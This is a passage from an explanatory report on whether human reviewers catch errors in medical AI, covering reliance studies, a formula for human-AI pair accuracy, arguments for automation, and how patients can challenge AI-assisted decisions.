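*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) measures both helpful and harmful reliance on AI. The researchers built CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease by searching guidelines and textbooks, and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and rated whether each passage supported the answer. They could then keep or change their original answer.

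The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Altogether they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong and CORA was right, a relative AI reliance (RAIR) of 64.3%. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 64.6%. Chanda and colleagues describe this as discriminating reliance rather than indiscriminate deference, which would have produced an RSR close to zero. That description fits the overall result, though the physicians also turned down correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where it would have corrected their answer.

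The picture changes when the cases are split by whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| Measure | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR (adopted correct advice) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| RSR (resisted wrong advice) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians had some reason to pay attention to the citations. CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most physician raters saw support in at least one passage, and 65.8% when most did not. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct. When physicians took such a passage as support for a wrong answer, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

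That RSR comes from only 23 cases, and its confidence interval runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not vary citation quality at random. Physicians who were already inclined to change their minds may have rated the passages more generously, in which case the citations would explain less of the change. A stronger experiment would pair both right and wrong answers with good citations, irrelevant citations or none.

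Even the overall RSR overstates how well the physicians worked as a safeguard, because it leaves out the cases where their own first answer was wrong. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 decisions. Before seeing CORA's answers, the physicians had been right in 48 of these and wrong in 44. Their final answer was right in 31 of the 48 and none of the 44, so they stopped about a third of CORA's errors.

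A high average score can hide this problem. A physician who copied CORA every time would have scored about 87.5%, higher than the physicians' 82.6%, but would have corrected none of its errors.

### Evidence from more realistic settings

Wrong advice was far more common in most of these experiments than it should be in a working clinic, which inflates the average loss. It made up 30% of Dratsch's main test set, half of the cases in the flawed group of Qazi's trial and just over half of those in Choudhury's experiment. If wrong advice lowers a doctor's score by 28 points on the cases it affects, the average loss is 14 points when the software is wrong in half of cases, but 1.4 points when it is wrong in 5%.

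In practice, however, reviewers could be less likely to catch any single error. People who see a mistake in every second case have good reason to stay alert, whereas a radiologist may see hundreds of correct outputs in a row. The experiments also differ from real work in that doctors who worked from written cases couldn't ask the patient another question, and their mistakes hurt nobody.

Some apparent deference may also be coincidence. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations. Doctors who couldn't see it did so in 38.8%, presumably because the same symptoms had misled them. An experiment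 without this comparison would have counted every match as deference. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish how much seeing the AI's suggestion increased agreement with it.

The best contrary evidence comes from a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which studied 2,069 participants and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. For two thirds of the participants, a chatbot took a medical history before the appointment and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and tests. The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. When Tao and colleagues compared the specialists' notes, they could hardly tell which patients had used the chatbot, and they found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

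Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that the specialists did not adopt the chatbot's content directly. It is evidence against wholesale copying, but if the chatbot mostly suggested what the specialists would have decided anyway, copying would hardly have changed the notes. The analysis also pools all cases, so it can't show what specialists did on the rare occasions when the chatbot was badly wrong.

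*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a Kenyan study in which an AI assistant, used in ordinary practice at 16 primary care clinics, gave actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters. Sixty-seven of these recommendations, more than half, appeared in the final records, which suggests that clinicians filtered out about 42%. A harmful recommendation in a record does not always injure a patient, and a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days.

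Reviewers can trust AI too little as well as too much. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of them. Other studies described clinicians who dismissed alerts, or who lost trust sharply after seeing an error even though the system was performing about as well as expected. A remedy that only makes reviewers more suspicious could therefore lead them to reject more wrong advice (higher RSR) but also more correct advice that would have benefited patients (lower RAIR).

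### Training and explanations

People have proposed more remedies for deference than they have tested. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that the reviews it covered mostly recommend remedies without evaluating how well they work. Randomised experiments have studied explanations, warnings, withholding the AI's output, and the order in which the doctor and the AI answer, but not all of them measure deference to wrong advice.

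Training is an obvious remedy, and EU law will require it for people who oversee high-risk systems. But wrong recommendations still misled the physicians in Qazi's trial, who had completed 20 hours of training. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. It does show that having completed training is poor evidence that a reviewer will catch errors.

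Explanations are supposed to let reviewers check the reasoning behind an output. Jabbour's 2023 experiment tested this by giving a randomly chosen half of the clinicians heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. When the model was biased, clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points with heatmaps and 11.3 without them. The difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point benefit. Some heatmaps highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To spot the bias from such a heatmap, a clinician had to realise that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and age as a sign of pneumonia.

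Explanations can also lead reviewers to accept AI advice more quickly. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* covers an experiment that compared local explanations, which are about the image being reviewed, with global ones, about how the system works in general. When the AI was right, doctors were 92.8% accurate with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were 23.6% accurate with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Local explanations made correct advice more persuasive but did not help doctors spot wrong advice. One of the researchers said that doctors given local explanations tended to trust the AI more quickly whether or not it was right.

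Part of the problem is technical. Many explanation methods approximate the model's internal computation after it has made its prediction. As Sánchez explains, such an explanation doesn't reproduce that computation, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. CORA's citations avoid this weakness because the physician can read the source, but the physicians still had trouble telling when a relevant passage didn't prove the answer.

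### Warnings and withheld outputs

A warning about the particular case has better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, in which 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. A randomly chosen group also received a nudge that combined ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to set realistic expectations, with an accuracy rating for each recommendation, marked by a green, amber or red signal. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

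The physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than the others, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small. The result is still promising, and it makes sense because the signal directs reviewers' limited attention to the cases that need it most. Qazi and colleagues tested the signal and the general accuracy figure together, so it is unclear whether the figure added anything.

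Besides reminding physicians to think, the signal gives them a second opinion from other AI models, so it works only if those models detect the error. They may detect errors that researchers planted in ChatGPT's answers more easily than errors that arise because the models learned from similar data. If all the models make the same mistake, the physician sees a reassuring green light beside it. A clinic would need to test the signal on errors from ordinary use before relying on it.

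Another approach is to withhold outputs that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) with 259 American clinicians who treated written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each clinician first worked on three cases without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to see either all of the AI's predictions or a version that replaced the potentially harmful ones with the message "the model defers to you".

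For the conditions where the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions. Withholding those predictions recovered only part of the loss, and clinicians more often failed to treat a condition that the patient had. This increase in missed treatment was clearest among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though everyone in this group had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this.

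This matters because missed treatment may be more dangerous than unnecessary treatment for these patients. The experiment also favored the method because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and could withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to make the test more realistic. A working system has to select which outputs to withhold without knowing the correct diagnoses, usually by using its own confidence scores, so it would still show errors with high scores.

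Withholding AI predictions also deprives reviewers of help. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* found in a computer simulation that hiding poor predictions improved joint performance when the human was better at the task than the machine, but showing every prediction worked better when the machine was better. A hospital would therefore need to know how well its doctors perform without the software before deciding what to hide from them.

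### Answering first and planting errors

If reviewers anchor on the first answer they see, they could record their own before seeing the AI's, as the German radiologists partly did. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared AI as a first opinion, AI as a second opinion and conventional resources. Both ways of using AI improved doctors' diagnoses over conventional resources, which supports using AI in either order but doesn't establish that answering first protects doctors from wrong advice.

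Chanda's results suggest that recording an answer before seeing the AI's is not enough by itself to prevent deference. Every physician in that study did so, and they still gave up correct answers in most of the cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so it can't show whether physicians would have deferred even more without this step. Recording an answer first also takes time, which is hard to justify to a hospital that bought the software to save time. The clearest practical benefit of this step may be that it provides the data for calculating RAIR and RSR.

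A hospital could also measure deference by mixing cases with known answers but wrong AI outputs into a reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many of those outputs the reviewer rejects. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend testing how users respond to incorrect advice before a system goes into use and tracking how often they agree with the system afterwards. Sánchez suggests monitoring how often doctors override the software and testing their performance without it. Neither paper offers trial evidence that such checks reduce deference or protect patients.

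Planted errors would measure how often reviewers catch the software's mistakes. Ordinary records don't measure this, because nobody knows at the time which of the software's real outputs are wrong. Planted errors have to look like real ones, and the hospital must remove them before anyone acts on them. If a reviewer catches 13 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 65%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. A hospital could get a more precise figure by pooling results across a department, but it would then know less about any individual reviewer.

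Telling reviewers about the errors they missed might also teach them to look harder. The nurses and doctors in Choudhury's experiment got such feedback after every case and earned points for each correct decision, but they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The experiment had no group without feedback for comparison, so we can't tell whether the feedback helped.

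## Whether human and machine together make fewer errors

Human reviewers could reduce errors overall even if they accept some wrong AI advice and reject some right advice. Doctors who use AI usually make fewer errors than doctors who work alone, but they often make more than the AI would by itself. The comparison with the AI alone matters more for judging human review as a safeguard, because a hospital that adds a reviewer to an AI system assumes the reviewer will remove more errors than they introduce.

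### Working out the accuracy of the pair

Suppose a doctor and an AI system answer the same yes-or-no questions. The AI is right with probability a, and the doctor, working alone, is right with probability h. Their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely than usual to be wrong when the AI is wrong. The doctor answers first, then sees the AI's answer, and never changes an answer that the two share. There are four possibilities:

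- Both are right, with probability ha, and the final answer is right.
- The doctor is wrong and the AI is right, with probability (1 − h)a. The doctor adopts the right answer in a share of these cases equal to the relative AI reliance (RAIR).
- The doctor is right and the AI is wrong, with probability h(1 − a). The doctor keeps the right answer in a share of these cases equal to the relative self-reliance (RSR).
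- Both are wrong, with probability (1 − h)(1 − a), and the final answer is wrong.

Adding up the cases that end with a right answer gives:

Accuracy of the pair = ha + (1 − h)a·RAIR + h(1 − a)·RSR

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, a doctor is right 80% of the time, and the doctor relies on the AI at rates close to those Chanda and colleagues measured among physicians answering questions about skin disease. In 1,000 cases, both are right in 720. Only the AI is right in 180, and the doctor switches to its answer in about 115 of them (RAIR 0.64). Only the doctor is right in 80, and the doctor keeps the right answer in 52 of them (RSR 0.65). With the AI's help, the doctor is right in 887 cases, or 88.7%, which is well above the doctor's 80% alone but below the AI's 90%.

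The AI alone would make 100 errors. The doctor corrects 52 of them but adds about 65 by overruling the AI when it was right, so together they make about 113. The earlier calculation about review and appeals overstated the benefit of review because it counted the errors that reviewers catch but not the ones they add.

The pair beats the machine only if the errors removed outnumber the errors added:

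h(1 − a)·RSR > (1 − h)a·(1 − RAIR)

Dividing both sides by (1 − RAIR) and by h(1 − a)... gives a version that is easier to use:

RSR ÷ (1 − RAIR) > [a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [h ÷ (1 − h)]

The left side measures how well the doctor tells good advice from bad, and the right side compares the AI's odds of being right with the doctor's. In the example, the left side is 1.81 and the right side is 2.25, so the doctor and AI together make more errors than the AI alone. With the same doctor and the same reliance on the AI, review would reduce errors for any AI that was right less than about 88% of the time.

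| AI alone | Doctor with AI | AI errors removed per 1,000 cases | Errors added per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.6% | 104 | 58 |
| 90% | 88.7% | 52 | 65 |
| 95% | 90.8% | 26 | 68 |
| 99% | 92.4% | 5 | 71 |

When a machine is more accurate, doctors have fewer of its errors to catch and more correct answers that they might wrongly change. In practice, doctors would probably defer to it more. That would bring the pair's average performance close to the machine's, but only because the doctors had mostly stopped reviewing its answers.

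Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general version that does not assume independent errors. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person always keeps an answer when the two agree, the pair is more accurate than either alone exactly when the person overrules more wrong AI answers than right ones.

### When both make the same mistakes

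A doctor and an AI system may both struggle with a blurred scan or a rare disease. If the accuracies and reliance rates in the example stayed the same, but the doctor was also wrong on 50 of the AI's 100 errors instead of 20, the pair's accuracy would fall only slightly, from 88.7% to just under 88%. The share of the AI's errors that the doctor stops would fall from 52% to about 33%. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy would hardly notice how much weaker its safeguard had become.

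A pair does better when the doctor and the AI make fewer errors on the same cases, but that isn't always enough. Even if the doctor were never wrong on the same case as the AI, this pair would reach only 89.3% accuracy, because the doctor would still reject too much correct advice.

The study of the skin disease assistant CORA allows a check on the formula, using figures derived here from the counts that Chanda and colleagues published. CORA was right in 473 of the 521 decisions that the physicians first got right and in 171 of the 215 that they first got wrong. In total, CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), compared with 608 (82.6%) for the assisted physicians.

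If the errors were independent, the formula would predict about 619 right answers. But the physician and CORA were both wrong in 44 decisions, compared with the 27 expected by chance. Using the real overlap, the formula gives 473 + 110 + 31 = 614. The actual total was six lower because in six decisions the physician and CORA were both right at first and the physician then switched to a wrong answer, which the formula does not account for. Altogether, the physicians corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors and added 67 new ones.

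CORA's lead may come partly from the questions, which were taken from public exam-style collections that the underlying model could have seen in training. On open-ended questions from case reports published after that training, a version of CORA built on Llama 4 scored 62.2%. The formats are too different to compare the scores directly, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a lead on exam questions will carry over to its patients.

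### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 106 experiments from many fields. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that the result depended on which partner was better alone. Combinations did better than the human alone when the human was the better partner (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). This is expected given the condition above.

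Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 run covers 420 papers and shows the same pattern, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of human or AI alone. The loss figure comes from only 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, and not all of these were medical. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues, which also found that teams outperformed both the human and the AI alone less often than expected.

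Campagner and colleagues looked more closely at seven sets of clinical data in which doctors answered before and after seeing an AI's answer. The reliance rates in this table are calculated from their counts.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Risk of gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
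| Inflamed bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

Doctors with AI did better than either doctors or AI alone in only three of the seven tasks, and in all three the doctors alone were at least as good as the AI. Campagner and colleagues blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest instead that the doctors deferred too little. In the other four tasks, doctors resisted wrong advice, with an RSR of 85% or more, but took correct advice less than half the time. Five of the seven AI systems were simulations, so the researchers could partly control how good the AI was, and doctors might treat a familiar product differently.

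*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI outperformed most of them, but its advice did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight.

### Two trials of diagnosis with a chatbot

The best-known result on doctors and chatbots is now mostly of historical interest. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work on up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without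 it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Some of that gap probably came from how people used the chatbot. The researchers had refined their prompt for the solo runs, while the physicians had to work out what to ask. The solo score also comes from only three runs through the six cases.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tried to improve how clinicians worked with GPT-4 rather than the model itself. They used the same cases and scoring but instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the clinician's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Seventy clinicians took part. Those who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%, and those who answered first averaged 82%, up from 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, but its lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant,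 so it's unclear from this trial whether they were slightly worse than the AI or equally good.

The 75% baseline came from the answers that one group of clinicians gave before consulting the AI, and some of their improvement might have come from looking at the case again. After they consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues also found a problem with asking the doctor to answer first. Clinicians in that group pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently but seems to have anchored on those answers. In a sample of these cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Such anchoring makes the doctor's and the AI's errors more likely to overlap. An obvious remedy is to have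 each answer before seeing the other's answer.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which combining separate answers from people and AI models was more accurate than combining answers from people alone or models alone. The people and the models made systematically different errors, which tended to cancel out. This is good evidence that human judgement still adds information, but pooling several opinions differs from one tired doctor deciding whether to accept an alert.

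### Changing the workflow

Breast screening offers the strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

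In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 before anyone read it. According to The Hospitalist, one radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The software also supported the radiologists as they read. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans needed only one reader. At that rate, 100 women required about 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction close to the 44.2% fall in workload that the trial recorded.

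| Outcome | AI-supported | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, because it would have risen if single readers had missed dangerous tumours more often. The trial team had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening met that standard, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

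Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening finds. It rose mainly because the AI group had 1.4 more detections per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might have caused harm after the trial's two-year window, and early treatment could help those women. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. As Sánchez notes, none of the trial's analyses measured this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

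Routing scans by AI score worked in MASAI, while chatbot advice did little for Goh's physicians, partly because the routing did not depend on anyone's trust. A doctor who receives advice must decide each time whether to take it, and much of the AI's ability is lost in that decision. In MASAI, the score determined how many people read the scan, whether or not the radiologist believed it. The routing also allowed for the software's mistakes, since one radiologist still checked for cancer in the scans it wrongly scored as low risk.

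Routing only removed readings, so it can't explain the additional detections. These must have come from the software's support during reading (a score of 10, for example, gives a radiologist good reason to look hard), or perhaps from radiologists having more time and energy for each scan. The trial tested routing and support together, so it can't separate these effects.

In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but this was an exploratory comparison between studies that also differed in other ways. Rajpurkar has proposed going further than MASAI by having AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest. The clinicians would see the AI's advice only when they were unsure.

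MASAI shows that one or two radiologists with AI can match or outperform two without it. Because the trial had no group in which AI worked alone, it does not show whether adding a radiologist improves on the software.

### Losing the skill to check

Deskilling, the loss of unaided ability through regular use of an aid, could lower h after the hospital buys the software. If the doctor in the worked example slipped from 80% to 70% and nothing else changed, the pair would fall from 88.7% to 84.8%, and the doctor would stop about 46 of every 100 AI errors instead of 52.

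The main evidence comes from Polish colonoscopy centres. Doctors there look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and software can highlight possible ones on the screen. Sánchez reports that in colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found an adenoma 28.4% of the time before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% of the time afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

This was an observational comparison of two periods, so something other than lost skill could explain the drop, such as healthier patients or busier doctors in the later period. Detection rates vary widely for such reasons. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, doctors without AI found adenomas in 40.4% of patients in one and 20.3% in the other. Sánchez treats the Polish result as a signal from a single study, which seems right.

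Those two trials also provide some counterevidence, though they did not test for lost skill. With the software on, detection rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. A patient whose doctor always has the software may therefore be better off even if the doctor's ability without it declines. The danger is greatest when the software breaks down, or when it misses something and the hospital relies on the doctor to notice. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to months with or without AI and then test all of them without it.

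### The case for keeping people out of the loop

Requiring a human reviewer harms patients if the reviewer adds more errors than they remove. In *Automation Rights*, the law professor Lobel (2024) argues that the law should sometimes require automation and even prohibit human intervention. In Lobel's view, lawmakers apply a double standard because they ask whether an AI system is risky but rarely ask how it compares with the people who do the job now. Lobel also argues that they tend to insist on a human most firmly when the stakes are highest, which is when having the better decision-maker matters most.

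Lobel's best example is from aviation, where airliners may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. In this airspace, the rules give routine control to the autopilot because it holds altitude better than a pilot does. But the pilots stay in the cockpit and can take over in an emergency, so the example supports moving people from routine control ("in the loop") to supervision ("on the loop") rather than removing them.

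Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors made a similar case for medicine in August 2026. Their JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that AI alone will probably outperform both physicians and physicians with AI at tasks such as diagnosis and managing chronic disease. They rely partly on the 2024 meta-analysis and on doctors' tendency to reject good advice, and they argue that deskilling would widen the gap. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists their caveats, including that most of the evidence comes from simulated patients. In one of the studies they cite, the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Two of the co-authors have a financial stake in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

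Sánchez describes a trial in which an autonomous system checked 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist reading the images at the point of care. The system detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't, which met the targets agreed with the American regulator. The task is narrow, and without the system many people with diabetes might not have their eyes examined at all.

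Some replies to Emanuel address what patients want rather than whether doctors reduce errors. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want treatment from a language model. He may be right about what patients want, but a patient who prefers a doctor can still get a worse diagnosis from one.

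A better objection, which the physician Sumant Ranji raises in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, is that good scores on separate tasks do not guarantee better health. In the Kenyan clinics, AI improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. That trial compared clinicians with and without AI, so it doesn't show how AI alone would have done, but it does show that higher scores may do little for patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that most studies measure short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

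Average accuracy also treats all errors alike. In the worked example, the doctor removed 52 errors and added 65. Review would still reduce harm if the removed errors were on average more than 1.25 times as harmful as the added ones. This could easily happen if the doctor catches a fatal drug dose and adds a few unnecessary blood tests. The added errors could also be the more harmful ones, as they were when Jabbour's clinicians left more patients untreated after the researchers withheld the AI's predictions. Few of the experiments above weight errors by the harm they would do.

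Crootof and colleagues list roles that reviewers can serve besides correcting errors, and these can be good reasons to keep doctors involved. Hospitals that want a person involved for the patient's sake should say so, and should not present that person as a check on errors unless they have measured how many errors he or she stops.

The hardest problem for full automation is knowing when the machine is no longer better than people. Sánchez cites a sepsis prediction model, already in use in hospitals, that scored 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A hospital that took doctors out of routine cases would still need some of them to assess a random sample without seeing the AI's answer. Those doctors would need enough regular practice for their answers to be worth comparing with the AI's.

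## How a person challenges a decision made with AI

When a reviewer approves a wrong AI output, the person it harms may be the only one left who can notice the mistake. For a challenge to work, that person has to learn that AI played a part, get the reasons for the decision, file in time, get a fresh review from someone who can change the result, and receive a remedy. The organisation then has to fix whatever caused the error.

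Suppose a public health authority pays for 20 hours of home care a week for a woman with multiple sclerosis. Software reads her records and recommends 12 hours, and an official approves the cut. The software relied on a two-year-old note saying she could climb stairs, but she no longer can.

### From the letter to the appeal

The letter about the cut may not mention software. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017, but the public first heard of it in October 2018, when researchers published a paper about it. People who know about the software may still not realize that they were treated unfairly. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used recruitment software that rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age, and each rejection looked ordinary. One applicant reapplied with the same details but a later date of birth and got an interview.

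Once the woman knows about the software, she needs to find out that the note about the stairs changed the outcome. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or going to court. Teachers in Houston suspected that an algorithm had rated them unfairly, but they could not get an explanation because the algorithm's developer treated the method as a trade secret, and they had to sue their school district. A hundred pages of technical documentation might not help the woman any more than getting no explanation.

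She also has to find the right place to complain, and the deadline may run from the date of the letter even if the reasons arrive weeks later. Her options may include the authority's complaints office, an ombudsman (an independent official who settles disputes outside court), a regulator and a court. An ombudsman is usually cheaper and faster than a lawsuit. Some organisations deny the problem. When an Instagram user described a troubling exchange with Tessa, a chatbot run by the American charity NEDA for people with eating disorders, a NEDA vice president accused the user of lying. The vice president retracted the accusation after other users objected.

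An appeal officer who reads the same old note will also conclude that the woman can climb stairs, but a home visit would show within minutes whether she can. The bioethicist Søren Holm has argued for a right to a second opinion when AI is involved in a patient's care. In slides for a talk, Holm (2024) lists this right alongside the rights to know about the AI, contest its output and refuse it. A second opinion would help this woman only if it came from someone who met her and could restore her hours.

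If the authority restores her hours but leaves the old note in place, the software may cut them again next year. Other patients with outdated records may be losing care too. Somebody has to find out why the note was out of date and search for similar cases, but a complaints office may have no power to make the software team do this.

The losses at each step of a challenge add up. A wronged person has to learn about the AI, obtain usable reasons, file in time and win the review. In a hypothetical case where 70% of people get through each step, only 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) get their decision corrected. If everyone received perfect reasons and nothing else improved, the share would rise to just 34%. A right to an explanation therefore can't make up for a poor appeals process.

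### Kinds of remedy

Winning the appeal may not give the woman back everything she lost. Correction restores her 20 hours. Compensation pays for harm that correction can't undo, such as a fall during the weeks when nobody came. A sanction punishes the authority. A guarantee of non-repetition commits it to change the system or stop using it. An organisation can provide any one of these without the others.

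In 2020, British exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned and went back to teachers' assessments. The correction did not make up for the distress and lost opportunities that the delay had caused. The Dutch government paid €30,000 each in compensation to families whom officials, using an algorithm, had wrongly accused of benefits fraud. The payments did nothing by themselves to prevent a similar mistake.

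Sanctions may not help the injured person. The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces parts of the Act, fine companies, but the fines go into the EU's general budget. They might still make other companies more careful.

A regulator can sometimes order a correction without a court. Finnish police used Clearview AI's facial recognition software without proper privacy safeguards to look for possible victims of child sexual abuse. The country's data protection ombudsman ordered that the victims be told of the breach and that Clearview erase their data.

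### Challenging a decision as a group

Some errors are almost impossible to prove one case at a time. Suppose software refuses extra care to 30% of patients from one ethnic group and 20% of patients from another, although their needs are the same. Bias then causes about 10 of every 30 refusals in the first group, but nobody can tell which 10. Each refused patient can show only a one-in-three chance that bias caused the refusal, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard that many civil courts use. As a group, the patients can show the pattern and share the cost of proving it.

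The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, either to stop an illegal practice or to obtain compensation. The AI Act extends this right to breaches of its own rules, and under the 2026 amendment the extension applies from July 27. But the directive covers only consumers' claims against businesses, so a group of home care patients in dispute with a public health authority would probably need another route, as would farmers in dispute with a paying agency.

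### What a patient should be told

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, set out what patients would need to know to dispute a diagnosis. They start from the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, which requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In their view, this should mean enough information to contest the decision, because a right to disagree is worth little without it.

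They derive 13 pieces of information from patients' interests in privacy and in avoiding discrimination and harm. This table gives invented answers for a man whose clinic has told him his mole is harmless.

| Dimension | What the patient can ask | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
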